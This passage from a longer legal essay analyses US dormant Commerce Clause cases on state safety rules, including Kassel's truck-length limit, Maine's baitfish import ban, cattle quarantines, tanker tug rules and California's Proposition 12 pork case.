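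Iowa also argued that the comparison was biased. Driving doubles paid better, so drivers with seniority tended to take those jobs, and driver error was the leading cause of accidents. Doubles might have looked safe because better drivers drove them. Stuart accepted that many of the studies might be biased, but he thought some favoured singles and others doubles.

Another problem with Iowa's rule was that it allowed 60-foot doubles, which companies made by coupling a standard trailer to an unusually short one. Hardly anyone used these outside Iowa. Uncontradicted evidence showed that the 65-foot doubles Iowa banned were more stable, so even if two trailers were more dangerous than one, the rule allowed the less stable kind of double.

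The rule cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year, of which Consolidated paid about $2 million. It also made trucks travel farther, because doubles that would have crossed Iowa on Interstate 80 went through Missouri on a mostly two-lane highway. Raymond Kassel, the director of Iowa's transportation department, agreed at trial that the rule caused more accidents and deaths overall. He said his main concern was Iowa's citizens and highways.

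Iowa did get a safety benefit from its ban on the longer doubles. Its transportation department had predicted that legalising them would bring roughly 75,000 more truck trips into the state each year, and more trucks would mean more accidents. Stuart accepted this as a legitimate local concern, but gave it less weight because Iowa got the benefit by diverting the trucks to its neighbours, where they caused more accidents than Iowa avoided. In the formula for expected benefit, the fraction of the risk removed was positive for Iowa alone but became negative when its neighbours were included.

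Stuart wrote that he was "not particularly comfortable" with striking down the law. He said the presumption in favour of safety laws would have decided the case for Iowa if the companies had not shown that doubles were as safe as singles.

In *Consolidated Freightways Corporation of Delaware v. Kassel*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed the ruling against Iowa, though it agreed that Iowa, unlike Wisconsin, had argued its case "zealously". The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to three in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981), but the six justices in the majority did not agree on the reasons.

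### Three ways to judge the same law

Powell wrote a plurality opinion, meaning that it had the support of the largest group of justices who agreed with the result, but not of a majority of the court. Justices Byron White, Blackmun and John Paul Stevens joined it. Powell reviewed the trial evidence on braking, turning, spray and accidents, and accepted Stuart's finding that doubles were as safe as singles. He weighed the lack of any significant safety benefit against the substantial burden on commerce and found the law unconstitutional.

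Iowa had asked the Court to defer to its judgment on truck length. Powell refused, largely because of the exemptions. Cities on the state border could adopt the neighbouring state's length limit, and five of Iowa's ten largest cities qualified. Single-trailer trucks carrying livestock or farm vehicles could be 60 feet long. Iowa truck makers could get permits to ship trucks up to 70 feet long. Iowa allowed oversized mobile homes on its roads only if they were coming from a place in the state or going to an Iowa resident.

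The origin of the border-city exemption also counted against Iowa. In 1974 the legislature passed a bill allowing 65-foot doubles everywhere in the state, but Governor Robert Ray vetoed it, saying it would help only a few Iowa companies while giving "a great advantage" to trucking firms from other states. Iowa enacted the exemption shortly afterwards. Powell concluded that Iowa seemed to want less through traffic, whether or not the trucks were dangerous.

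Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought Powell had "asked and answered the wrong question". He thought judges should identify the lawmakers' actual purpose and ask whether they could rationally have believed, on the evidence available to them, that the law would serve it. He argued that judges should disregard what experts said at a trial years later, because otherwise a law's validity would depend on how well the state's lawyers litigated.

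Wisconsin's case shows why this worried him. In 1978 the Court had acknowledged that the outcome could depend on the lawyers' work, and Wisconsin's lawyers had barely defended a rule nearly identical to Iowa's. Under that approach, a state could keep a law that another state lost because it hired better experts.

Brennan's test is lenient toward a state that acted for safety reasons, but he did not think Iowa had. He relied on the veto, in which Ray's main concern was that thousands more trucks would enter the state. Brennan treated this as protectionism, even though Iowa was pushing mostly accidents and road wear onto its neighbours. He voted to strike down the law without deciding whether doubles were dangerous. Later courts have used his approach to evidence in cases where the state's purpose was not in doubt.

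Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Stewart. He asked first whether the limit was a rational safety measure, and then whether its benefits were more than "slight or problematical". He thought a judge should compare the actual safety benefits with the burden on commerce only to check whether safety was a pretext for discrimination. He would conclude that it was if the benefits were demonstrably trivial and the burden was great.

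He also objected to Powell's comparison. Every state limits the length of trucks, and any limit will look arbitrary to someone whose truck is slightly too long. A 55-foot truck may be much safer than a 105-foot one even if nobody can detect a difference in safety for each extra five feet. If a company could win by showing that five more feet did no measurable harm, Rehnquist wrote, it could bring ten lawsuits and get a 105-foot limit that no court would have granted in one.

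He has a point that accident data could miss the effect of five extra feet. Consolidated's comparison covered 112 million miles and still could not rule out a 40 percent increase in accidents, so it could not have detected an effect that small. Iowa's evidence on passing also pointed to a small effect. A car going 55 miles an hour takes 13 or 14 seconds to clear a 60-foot truck going 52, and just over a second longer to clear a 65-foot one. In bad weather, the driver spends that extra second in the truck's spray. The added risk may well be real, but it would be very hard to find in accident records.

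However, Rehnquist's comparison doesn't match costs with benefits. The $12.6 million a year was the cost of banning 65-foot doubles, not of having a length limit at all, because nobody in the case wanted to run 105-foot trucks. To justify that cost, Iowa should have to point to the safety gained by excluding 65-foot doubles. The safety gained by excluding much longer trucks is irrelevant.

The series of ten lawsuits also seems unlikely, since a company would have to show a new burden each time. Banning a 70-foot truck burdens interstate traffic much less if the surrounding states ban it too. But Iowa's limit would then depend on what its neighbours chose, which was Rehnquist's other complaint and is harder to dismiss. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia also excluded 65-foot doubles, and he thought it odd that Iowa should lose mainly because those states were in the East and not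 next door.

Rehnquist was also unconvinced by the veto. Iowa had adopted its 60-foot limit in 1963, when very few states allowed 65-foot doubles, so Governor Ray's motives in 1974 could not explain why the state adopted it. This is a fair objection to calling the law protectionist from the start. It is a weaker reason to defer to the legislature, which had voted in 1974 to get rid of the limit.

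### What a majority did agree on

No method of judging the law won five votes in *Kassel*. Four justices weighed the trial evidence, two looked to the lawmakers' purpose, and three would have upheld the law unless its safety benefits were trivial. But the opinions overlap in ways that the vote for or against Iowa does not show.

In a footnote, Brennan wrote that once a court finds that a safety benefit is not "illusory, insubstantial, or nonexistent", it must let lawmakers weigh that benefit against other interests. Rehnquist pointed out that five justices, two on Brennan's side and three on his own, therefore opposed having courts weigh real safety benefits. Even Powell quoted an earlier statement by Blackmun to the same effect, but he also said that a safety law could fail if it improved safety only marginally and obstructed commerce substantially.

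The justices still disagreed on two important points. First, Powell might strike down a law with a small but real safety benefit if it greatly burdened interstate commerce, while the other five justices would apparently uphold it if its purpose was legitimate. Second, they differed on how a judge should decide whether a safety benefit is illusory. Powell relied on the trial court's findings, Brennan would have asked what lawmakers could rationally have believed, and Rehnquist wanted only enough evidence to show that truck length was related to safety and that the limit did some good.

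Powell's position in *Kassel* is hard to reconcile with the Court's 1968 decision upholding Arkansas's train crew laws. He distinguished that case by saying the Court had "easily perceived" a real contribution to safety. But the Court had upheld those laws despite the trial judges' findings, whereas Powell called the trial court's findings in *Kassel* controlling. Iowa's exemptions and the veto gave him a better reason to distrust the state, but they have little to do with how much safety either law provided.

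In his U.S. Supreme Court dissent, Rehnquist called this area of law "hopelessly confused" and complained that other states with similar limits now had no guidance on whether their laws were valid or how to defend them.

### Were the courts really looking for protectionism?

In *The Supreme Court and State Protectionism* (1986), Donald Regan, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposed a simpler explanation of the cases. Regan argued that although the justices often talked about balancing, in the central line of cases they were striking down laws that states had adopted to help local businesses against competitors from elsewhere. He also thought they should decide cases this way. Protectionism is hostile to the idea of a union, provokes retaliation and wastes resources, and judges can look for it without deciding how much a safety law is worth.

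Regan made this claim about laws that affect the movement of goods. He treated transport separately because the country also has an interest in an effective transport network linking the states. Still, two justices in *Kassel* relied on protectionism, so the question of how far it alone can explain the truck cases remains relevant.

The Illinois mudguard law in *Bibb* failed even though the trucking companies did not claim that it discriminated against interstate commerce, and Justice Douglas described it as nondiscriminatory. The law required the same guards on Illinois trucks as on trucks from other states, and nothing in his opinion suggests that Illinois was trying to protect a local business.

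*Raymond* fits better, because Wisconsin gave its own factories permits that it denied to others. Important Wisconsin industries also appeared to have asked for some of the other exemptions. But Powell said the exemptions were not decisive, and he declined to rule on whether the factory permits were invalid on their own. The highway commission gave the public's dislike of long trucks as its reason for the limit, and that dislike need not involve any wish to favour local firms.

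*Kassel* best supports Regan's explanation, because the governor had openly complained about helping competitors from other states. Even in *Kassel*, much of Iowa's aim was to keep traffic off its roads, which harms outsiders without necessarily helping any Iowa business compete. The trial judge found no discrimination, and Powell's plurality did not decide whether the law discriminated.

The evidence of favouritism made judges more suspicious of Wisconsin and Iowa, but the companies could win without it. Regan's separate treatment of transport fits all three results, since each law made trucks stop, change equipment or take a detour. Powell's balancing test fits them too, and we can't tell from three cases which is right. The choice matters for other kinds of safety law because, if the Court was protecting the transport network, these decisions are weaker precedents against a law that doesn't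 affect trucks or trains. *The Supreme Court's Latest Ruling on the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) observed that the justices who decided *Ross* were still divided over whether to look only for protectionism.

### Congress sets a national rule

Congress soon settled most of the truck dispute by statute. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 required states to allow doubles with 28-foot trailers on interstate highways and other principal roads. The rule remains in force, and according to the Federal Highway Administration, no state may set a limit below 28 feet for each trailer of a double on this network. A state ban on these trucks there would now face preemption.

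Congress had loosened the rules, but in 1991 it restricted combinations with two or more trailers on the national network to the types already in use on 1 June of that year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Truck Size and Weight* (1994). Congress could set both a minimum that states had to accept and a limit on further growth, while a judge deciding Consolidated's lawsuit could only uphold Iowa's rule or strike it down.

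The 1982 Act also ordered a study of how doubles affected safety, which can be compared with the trial judges' findings. The National Academies' *Twin Trailer Trucks* concluded that doubles probably had slightly more accidents per mile than singles under the same conditions. The three most reliable earlier analyses of rural highways estimated that doubles had 2 percent fewer, 6 percent more and 12 percent more accidents. For fatal accidents, the estimates were 7 percent fewer, 5 percent more and 20 percent more. The study also found that the rear trailer of a double was prone to roll over when the driver swerved, and that drivers generally preferred singles.

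But a company that switched to doubles needed about 9 percent fewer truck miles to haul the same freight. The study concluded that this roughly cancelled out any increase in accidents per mile, so doubles were about as safe as singles per ton of freight moved.

Stuart's finding holds up reasonably well against this. If he meant safety per mile, he probably slightly overstated the safety of doubles when he called them "as safe as, if not safer than" singles, and Iowa had some reason to doubt how they handled. But his conclusion that banning doubles would not make the roads safer overall still looks right, especially because the ban made some trucks drive further on worse roads.

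### A kind of doubt that a trial could resolve

In all three truck cases, as in the train cases, the rules' effect on safety was uncertain. The companies could test a mudguard, compare two kinds of truck on the same roads, and call officials to testify from states that had allowed doubles for years. The evidence was often imperfect, but it all concerned accidents that were already happening.

Of the states, Iowa came closest to relying on a prediction about a future hazard when it forecast 75,000 extra truck trips. But the forecast was still an estimate of how much a familiar danger would increase, and Stuart accepted it. He discounted the safety benefit because of where the accidents would happen, not because they hadn't happened yet.

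This limits what we can learn from the three decisions about the word "illusory". Powell applied it to Iowa's safety claim after a trial in which the company showed that the permitted trucks were no safer than the banned ones. If a state were guarding against an accident that had never occurred anywhere, neither side could offer such a comparison. The presumption in favour of safety laws would then matter much more than it did for trucks.

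## Must a state wait until a harm has happened?

In 1959 Maine made it illegal to import live baitfish. The state later defended the ban as protection against parasites and foreign species, but nobody knew whether these would do harm in Maine's lakes, or how much. The trucking companies had accident records to compare, but neither side in this case had anything similar. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the ban in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), by eight votes to one.

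### Maine's ban on live baitfish

Robert Taylor, who ran a bait business in Maine, arranged a delivery of 158,000 live golden shiners, a species of minnow, from outside the state. Officials intercepted the shipment, and a federal grand jury indicted him under the Lacey Act, which makes it a crime to trade fish across state lines in violation of state law. Taylor argued that Maine's ban on importing live baitfish was unconstitutional and so could not support a prosecution. Maine joined the case to defend the ban.

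The ban applied only to fish from elsewhere, so Maine faced the strict test for discriminatory laws and had to prove that no neutral measure would protect its fisheries equally well. Maine argued that Congress had encouraged states to protect wildlife, so judges should apply the test less strictly. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had not made clear that it wanted a less strict test.

A magistrate heard three scientists for the prosecution and one for Taylor. The prosecution's scientists described two dangers. Three types of parasite were common in baitfish from other states but not in Maine's wild fish, and two of the three turned up in Taylor's shipment. Other species might also arrive mixed in with the bait and eat native fish, compete with them for food, or upset the lakes unpredictably. Taylor's shipment contained tadpoles and crayfish but no other fish. One scientist said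 that Maine's unusually clean lakes had originally supported a delicate community of just a few species.

According to the same scientists, inspection could not solve the problem. Taylor's shiners numbered about 70 to the pound, and checking that many for stray species was "a physical impossibility". Testing a fish for parasites meant killing it. Scientists could certify a whole shipment of salmon or trout by testing a sample, but they had no accepted method for baitfish. Officials could not hold a shipment at the border either, because the fish would die before the tests were done.

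Taylor's expert saw no scientific reason for the ban. He testified that none of the three parasites seriously threatened fish in the wild, and that nobody had developed a sampling method for baitfish because nobody needed one. He also said that professional bait farmers used freshly drained ponds, which kept other species out. The trial judge discounted his evidence on parasites, partly because most of it concerned commercial hatcheries and the expert did not know the fisheries of the Northeast.

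The judge found that the effects of the parasites were subject to "substantial uncertainties", that the effects of foreign species were similarly unpredictable, and that Maine had no workable alternative to a ban. An appeals court reversed. It could not see why Maine inspected other freshwater fish but refused to inspect baitfish, and it suspected protectionism because apparently no other state had a complete ban.

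Justice Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, sided with the trial judge. He wrote that whether a workable inspection method existed was a question of fact, and that appeals judges should accept the trial judge's answer unless it was clearly wrong. Even Taylor's expert agreed that no method existed. Taylor said scientists could easily develop one, but a prosecution witness had testified that the methods for salmon and trout took years of heavily funded research. Blackmun held that a state need not "develop new and unproven means of protection at an uncertain cost".

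Blackmun wrote that Maine could guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks" even if they might turn out to be negligible. He quoted the trial court's ruling in the same case, *U.S. v. Taylor* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, 1984), which held that the Commerce Clause did not force the state to "sit idly by" until its waters had suffered possibly permanent damage or until scientists agreed on which organisms were dangerous.

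A state has a reason to act early against a harm that may be irreversible, even if the harm is fairly unlikely. Maine could repeal its ban and let the trade resume if imported baitfish proved harmless, but it might never get rid of parasites that had spread through its wild fish. Blackmun did not spell out this comparison, but it helps explain why such uncertain evidence was enough. The argument gets weaker if nobody ever looks for the missing evidence. Blackmun left that work to Taylor and other bait dealers, who had a reason to do it, and wrote that Maine might no longer be able to justify its ban once they had a good test.

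The ban also couldn't keep out every fish, since some could swim into Maine from New Hampshire. Blackmun gave this little weight. He agreed with the magistrate that a state may try to limit an environmental risk even if it can't eliminate it.

Taylor's best evidence of protectionism came from a statement Maine's wildlife department wrote in 1981, when he was trying to get the ban repealed. The department asked why Mainers should spend money in Arkansas when they could spend it at home, and suggested that a local bait industry might find a lucrative export market. But these remarks took up three sentences in about 2,000 words. The department was answering the argument that Maine needed imports because it was short of bait, and was writing 22 years after the legislature passed the ban. Blackmun reasonably treated the remarks as weak evidence of why the legislature had acted.

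### Should doubt count against the state?

Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought "ambiguity about dangers and alternatives" should defeat the ban, because Maine was openly discriminating and so carried the burden of proof. He pointed out that golden shiners already thrived in Maine and supported a flourishing local industry. Other states also wanted healthy fish and managed with milder rules, such as permits.

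Stevens was right that the majority had let Maine meet part of its burden by showing that scientists were seriously uncertain about the danger, without showing that the danger was likely. If serious uncertainty were all a state had to show, it could probably exclude a great many new products.

But Maine also had to prove that it had no alternative. For parasites, the evidence was not ambiguous, since experts on both sides agreed that no accepted test existed. The evidence on foreign species was weaker. The trial judge never decided whether Maine could protect its lakes by admitting bait only from farms with freshly drained ponds, and the experts disagreed about how well that would work. Blackmun avoided this problem by relying on the parasites alone. The fact that shiners already lived in Maine does little to support Stevens's argument, because the state was worried about what the imported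 ones carried.

Under Stevens's rule, a state could rarely use an import ban against an uncertain hazard, because it would have to prove the danger before the damage occurred. Maine could have avoided the strict test by banning all live baitfish, including its own, but that would have closed a local trade that was, on the state's evidence, much less dangerous than imports.

### Quarantines for cattle

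Maine's ban worked like a quarantine, and judges had been reviewing state quarantines for more than a century. In 1872 Missouri banned bringing Texas, Mexican or Indian cattle into the state between March and November, to keep out a disease called Texas fever. Husen sued a railroad for damage he said it caused by breaking this law. The railroad argued that the law was unconstitutional, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Railroad Company v. Husen* (1878).

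The Court accepted that a state may inspect animals and keep out diseased ones. But it held that a state may not interfere with transport beyond what is "absolutely necessary for self-protection", and that judges should guard against needless intrusion. Missouri's law did not distinguish sick cattle from healthy ones, but it exempted cattle that had spent the whole previous winter in Missouri and cattle that crossed the state by rail or steamboat without being unloaded.

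The winter exemption made some sense, because people thought a northern winter reduced the risk of Texas fever. But Missouri exempted only cattle that had wintered in Missouri, so it excluded a steer that had wintered in Iowa even if the animal was just as safe. A similar Iowa law, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Kimmish v. Ball* (1889), followed the disease more closely. It admitted Texas cattle that had wintered anywhere north of the southern boundary of Missouri or Kansas.

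Maine's ban also kept out healthy animals as well as infected ones. But Maine had proved at a hearing that nobody could reliably tell them apart, and no such finding appears in the *Husen* opinion. The railroad's lawyer had argued that Missouri could have inspected the cattle at the state line instead. Inspection may have missed infected animals, though, since southern cattle could carry Texas fever without looking ill.

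New York did have evidence that inspection was not enough, and it won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mintz v. Baldwin* (1933). The state wanted to keep out Bang's disease, a highly infectious illness that makes cows miscarry and can give undulant fever to people who drink raw milk. It required imported dairy and breeding cattle to come from herds that an official in their home state had certified as free of the disease. Two breeders sent 20 cattle from Wisconsin with certificates for the animals but not their herds, so New York refused to let them deliver the cattle.

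A clean blood test did not prove that a cow was healthy, because the disease usually took about 60 days to become detectable, and sometimes considerably longer. A substantial percentage of the cattle that entered New York with clean tests turned out to have been infected. Some experts therefore advised admitting only cattle from clean herds. New York's order exempted cattle bound for immediate slaughter and beef cattle brought in for feeding or grazing. The Court described the order as an inspection measure and found that it did not burden commerce unnecessarily.

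New York had stronger evidence than Maine would have in 1986. The harm Bang's disease did to a herd was already known, and the only doubt was which animals had it. New York also restricted trade less, because a breeder with a healthy herd could get a certificate and sell in the state.

States could also wait for the damage and make those responsible pay for it. In *Missouri, Kansas & Texas Railway Co. v. Haber* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had not barred Kansas from making people liable for damage from diseased cattle. A state can pass such a law without predicting anything. But paying for dead cattle is much easier than paying for a wild fishery that may never recover.

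### Deer and elk in Washington State

In 1991 and 1992 Washington's wildlife department banned people from importing, keeping, breeding or selling several species, including mouflon sheep, sika deer, fallow deer and elk. Game farms in Washington, Oregon and British Columbia that raised these animals sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the West, ruled against them in *Pacific Northwest Venison Producers v. Smitch* (1994).

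The department feared, among other things, the meningeal worm, a parasite that kills every member of the deer family except its carrier, the white-tailed deer. Nobody had found it west of the Great Plains, possibly because the dry interior does not suit the snails and slugs that also host it. Some experts feared that an imported animal would infect the state's white-tailed deer, which would then pass the worm to other deer and elk there. Several of these steps were uncertain. Scientists had not even established whether animals other than white-tailed deer could carry the worm at levels too low to detect.

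The department also worried about tuberculosis, and about escaped animals competing or breeding with wild ones. It gathered its evidence in a one-sided way. After issuing emergency rules, it held a workshop on the risks and invited only experts who had already said they were worried about game farms. The trial judge ruled that the department had violated the farms' constitutional right to a hearing, but that ruling did not decide the Commerce Clause claim.

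Washington had banned the local trade in these animals as well as imports, so the Ninth Circuit found no discrimination and applied the Pike test. Another federal appeals court had treated a similar import ban as discriminatory. Under the Pike test, the farms had the burden of proof, but they offered so little evidence that the judges could not tell whether the lost trade was worth hundreds of dollars a year or hundreds of thousands.

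The farms proposed to replace the ban with testing, quarantine, tags, heavier fences and more law enforcement. The department produced detailed evidence that similar measures had failed elsewhere. Animals had escaped despite precautions, and people had altered tags to bring in animals from the East. The court held that the state should decide how much risk to its wildlife was acceptable. While the extent of the risk was in dispute, the state could "err on the side of excess". To win, the farms would have had to prove conclusively that their alternatives would eliminate the risk.

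This standard is close to impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that no deer will ever jump a fence. It also goes further than *Maine v. Taylor*, in which the Court accepted a factual finding that no alternative existed. But the farms in the Ninth Circuit case had shown hardly any burden on commerce. A company that could prove large losses in other states would have a good argument for a less demanding standard.

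### Oil tankers and gas trucks

Oil spills and gas explosions do happen, but it is uncertain whether one will happen in a particular harbour or city. A place that has never had such a disaster can't learn much about the chance of one from its own record.

In 1975 Washington passed a law to protect Puget Sound, a large inlet with six oil refineries beside it. The law required tankers of 40,000 to 125,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) to have safety features such as double bottoms and twin propellers or to travel with tugs, and it banned larger tankers. Atlantic Richfield, which owned one of the refineries, sued on the day the law took effect. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the design standards and the size limit but upheld the tug requirement.

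The tug requirement easily survived the Commerce Clause challenge. Escorting a 120,000-ton tanker cost less than one cent per barrel of oil, and the refineries were processing as much oil as before. Tug escorts for all of Atlantic Richfield's tankers cost an estimated $277,500 a year, while a double bottom and twin propellers would have added about $8.8 million to the price of one new 150,000-ton tanker. Justice White also compared tugs to local pilots, whom states had long been free to require because each harbour has its own hazards.

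White did not estimate how likely a spill was or how often a tug would prevent one, but the escorts cost so little that he hardly needed to. If a major spill would do $100 million of damage (a figure invented for illustration), the escorts for Atlantic Richfield's tankers would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of a major spill by about 0.3 percentage points.

The size limit raised a harder question, similar to the one about train length. Both sides accepted that experts disagreed in good faith about whether a few very large tankers were more likely to spill oil than many smaller ones carrying the same amount. White did not have to weigh this, because he found that federal law had displaced the limit. Justice Marshall, joined by Justices Brennan and Rehnquist, thought it had not, and he would have upheld the limit under the Pike test because the companies had not shown that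 it was ineffective or that it substantially burdened commerce. Under Marshall's approach, a real disagreement among experts helps the state, because the challenger has to prove its case.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed the preemption ruling years later. MarineLink's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Law Preempts State Tank Vessel Regulations* reported that the justices unanimously held that Congress had left states no room to regulate matters such as tanker design, maintenance and crew qualifications.

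New York City tried to prevent a disaster on land by barring tank trucks carrying hazardous gases unless they had no practical alternative route. Trucks bound for Long Island could pass through one part of the city, but only on a set route and outside rush hours. A truck belonging to Ritter Transportation then leaked propane on the George Washington Bridge and stopped all traffic there for eight hours. The city sued Ritter, and Ritter and a trade association challenged the rules. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against them in *National Tank Truck Carriers, Inc. v. City of New York* (1982).

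The city presented evidence that an accident there could be very bad because the danger grows with traffic and building density, and because leaking gas is more likely to explode where it can collect in subways and sewers. The truckers failed to show that driving through the city was safe. Their own witness said that the approved route added only 48 miles, or about an hour. Some drivers had waited at the roadside for the rush-hour ban to end, but the truckers did not convince the court that they couldn't have avoided this by scheduling trips better. The Second Circuit concluded that these inconveniences were not out of proportion to the public interest in avoiding a "catastrophic accident".

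The truckers also argued that the city was pushing the danger onto its neighbours, as Iowa had done with long trucks. The court answered that New York City, unlike Iowa, had no exemptions for local traffic, and that its detour mostly kept trucks inside the state. The court also doubted that trucking companies could sue on behalf of people living along the detour.

A better reply is that rerouting a gas truck can reduce the total danger. The longer route gives the truck more chances to crash, but a crash or leak will probably kill fewer people where fewer people live. Federal rules already required drivers to avoid heavily populated areas where practicable. Iowa's detour, by contrast, caused more accidents overall.

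### What the successful governments could show

Each of these governments could explain how a disaster would happen, though none proved that one was coming. People had already seen some of the steps. Taylor's shipment contained two of the feared parasites, cattle with clean blood tests had carried Bang's disease into New York, and a gas truck had leaked on a crowded bridge. The explanation was weakest in the game farm case, because nobody had found the worm anywhere in the West.

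Most of these states also had support from some experts, though not from all. Maine won with a divided panel of experts, and Washington's wildlife department won even though it had invited only one side to its workshop. To decide that a danger is plausible, a court may need only a few credible scientists who can explain how it would arise, which is much less evidence than the truck companies produced to show that long trucks were safe.

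Not every government had to prove that milder measures would fail. Maine did, because its law discriminated against interstate commerce, but in the game farm case the farms had to prove that milder measures would work. In the tug case, White upheld a cheap precaution without asking whether a cheaper one would have worked as well. The possibility of irreversible damage mattered most in the two wildlife cases. The court relied on how severe an accident would be in the gas case, and on the precaution's low cost in the tug case.

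### Could a state justify anything by naming a disaster?

If a state may act on an uncertain danger, it might seem able to defend any law by naming a large enough disaster. In the rough formula for expected benefit, a large enough loss can make up for almost any small chance. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $1 million, and a state that needs a larger benefit can imagine a larger loss. In his dissent, Stevens quoted a 1951 case about milk to raise a related worry, that the Commerce Clause would restrain very little if a law were valid simply because the state called it a health measure.

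Judges have several ways to stop this. Blackmun checked whether Maine's reasons were a sham or made up after the fact. A state that can't produce a credible expert or explain how the harm would happen should fail that check. A state with sincere reasons may still lose if its law excludes much more than the danger requires, as Missouri's did.

A real problem also does not entitle a state to put the burden of solving it on outsiders. Blackmun gave two examples in a footnote. New Jersey had banned waste from other states to save landfill space, and Oklahoma had banned the sale of its wild minnows outside the state to conserve them. Courts had struck down both laws because they burdened outsiders for no apparent reason except where they lived. In *Conservation Force, Inc. v. Manning* (2002), the Ninth Circuit similarly found that Arizona's cap on deer and elk hunting by nonresidents was discriminatory.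 It sent the case back so that the state could try to show that it had no other way to achieve its aim.

A precaution may also lose its justification as knowledge improves. Maine could keep its baitfish ban while nobody had a reliable way to test the fish, but perhaps not once someone developed one. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the risk remaining under a milder measure could at some point be small enough that judges should ignore it. It also accepted that overwhelming evidence against a rule might defeat it.

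These limits should stop a state that hides its real purpose, bans too much or ignores an inspection method that works. They constrain a state much less if it sincerely fears a very unlikely disaster, has some experts on its side and treats everyone alike. None of the courts said how small a chance is too small, and the Ninth Circuit did not specify its own cutoff.

The main limit left on such a state is the burden its law places on commerce, and these cases hardly tested that limit. The tug requirement cost less than a cent a barrel, the gas trucks lost about an hour, and the game farms never showed what they had lost. Maine's ban was absolute, but it covered only live bait. No court in these cases had to decide whether a remote chance of catastrophe could justify a rule that seriously disrupted a national industry.

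## What did the Supreme Court decide in the pork case, and what did it leave open?

Pork producers told the U.S. Supreme Court that a California law would disrupt their industry nationwide and had no connection to human health. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit 5–4, without deciding whether the law made anyone healthier. No five justices agreed on why the law survived the Pike test.

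### A sales ban on pork from confined pigs

More than 60 percent of California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork meat from a breeding pig or its offspring if the breeding pig was confined too tightly to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs and turn around freely. Each breeding pig must have at least 24 square feet. The measure also covers eggs and veal. A seller who breaks the ban commits a misdemeanour and may have to pay a civil fine, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 12*, the state's official analysis for voters. The office predicted that pork prices would rise because many farmers would have to remodel or rebuild their animal housing.

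Almost all of those pig farmers work outside California. The state's residents eat 13 percent of the country's pork, and 99.87 percent of that pork comes from hogs born elsewhere, according to the *Supreme Court Report* (2022), a digest from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued, but they conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as everyone else, so they could not rely on the rule against discrimination. They alleged that farmers would immediately have to spend between $290 million and $348 million to comply, or $13 per pig. Many farmers already kept pregnant sows in groups, but some of them would still have to change their barns. Meat processors would have to invest in separating and tracing compliant pork.

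No court tested these figures, because a federal district judge dismissed the case in April 2020, before either side had presented evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Unlike the trial judge in Iowa's truck case, the judges in *Ross* heard no testimony, so their decision is about what a challenger has to allege and gives little guidance on how a court should weigh conflicting experts.

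### The claim about food poisoning

Proposition 12 was mainly about cruelty, but it also made a health claim. According to its purpose clause, as quoted by the advocacy group Mercy For Animals (2021), extreme confinement threatens consumers and increases "the risk of foodborne illness". In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, supporters argued that products from tightly confined animals "threaten food safety". They reasoned that more humane housing could be more sanitary. Opponents replied that existing methods did more to prevent contamination and kept pigs from attacking each other.

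The producers alleged in their complaint that the law "has no connection to human health or foodborne illness". The Ninth Circuit quoted this allegation when it upheld the dismissal, in an opinion that the National Pork Producers Council (2021) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court.

Food poisoning is a real hazard, so the doubt was about whether the rule would reduce it. The connection was also indirect, because the rule requires space for breeding sows, while most pork in shops comes from their offspring.

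In May 2021, a year after the dismissal, the California Department of Food and Agriculture gave the critics more material in *Proposed Regulations* (2021), its proposed rules for enforcing the measure. National Hog Farmer's *NAMI*, a trade-press report on the meat industry's objections, quoted the agency as writing that the space standards "are not based in specific peer-reviewed published scientific literature". The agency added that scientists did not accept them as standards for reducing foodborne illness, and that its proposal did not "directly impact" the health of Californians.

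The agency also expected the rules to cost a typical breeding farm $100,000 a year, partly because more sows would die, according to the farming news site AGDaily. This somewhat supports the opponents' claim that roomier housing can be bad for pigs, though it does not show that the animals are worse off overall.

The agency wrote that science did not support these particular standards, such as 24 square feet per sow. It did not write that confinement has no effect on disease, and denying a direct impact leaves room for an indirect one. Critics have sometimes overstated this concession. Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the federal government about burdensome state laws, cited the statement against California's egg rules as an admission that the rules had no scientific basis as a health measure. Still, an agency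 with good evidence of a health benefit would probably have cited that evidence, so the statement suggests that the health claim was weak.

The majority's votes did not depend on whether the health claim was true. Gorsuch, in a part of his opinion that Thomas and Barrett joined, wrote that the law served "moral and health interests of some (disputable) magnitude", without estimating how large they were. Barrett, writing separately, relied on California's moral interest in keeping allegedly inhumane products out of its markets. Sotomayor and Kagan did not need to assess either interest because they thought the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. Roberts, who dissented with Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, would have left it to the Ninth Circuit to weigh the law's burdens against its benefits.

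The five justices who voted for California would probably have done so even if the state had formally admitted that its law had no health benefit. Four of them found the alleged burden insufficient, and Barrett could have relied on the moral interest. *Ross* is therefore weak authority for letting a state defend a costly law with an unsupported safety claim.

### No general rule against effects in other states

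The producers also argued for a near-automatic ban on state laws that have effects in other states. All nine justices refused to recognise such a ban. Under it, the law's benefits would hardly have mattered.

The pork producers relied on the New York milk case of 1935 and two later cases about alcohol prices. New York had required liquor distillers to affirm that they charged no more in New York than in other states, and Connecticut had required the same of out-of-state beer merchants. Gorsuch saw the same protectionism in the alcohol laws as in the milk law. New York's liquor law, for example, made distillers give up any cost advantages they had over local rivals. He also warned against reading phrases from these opinions, such as "practical effect," as though they came from a statute.

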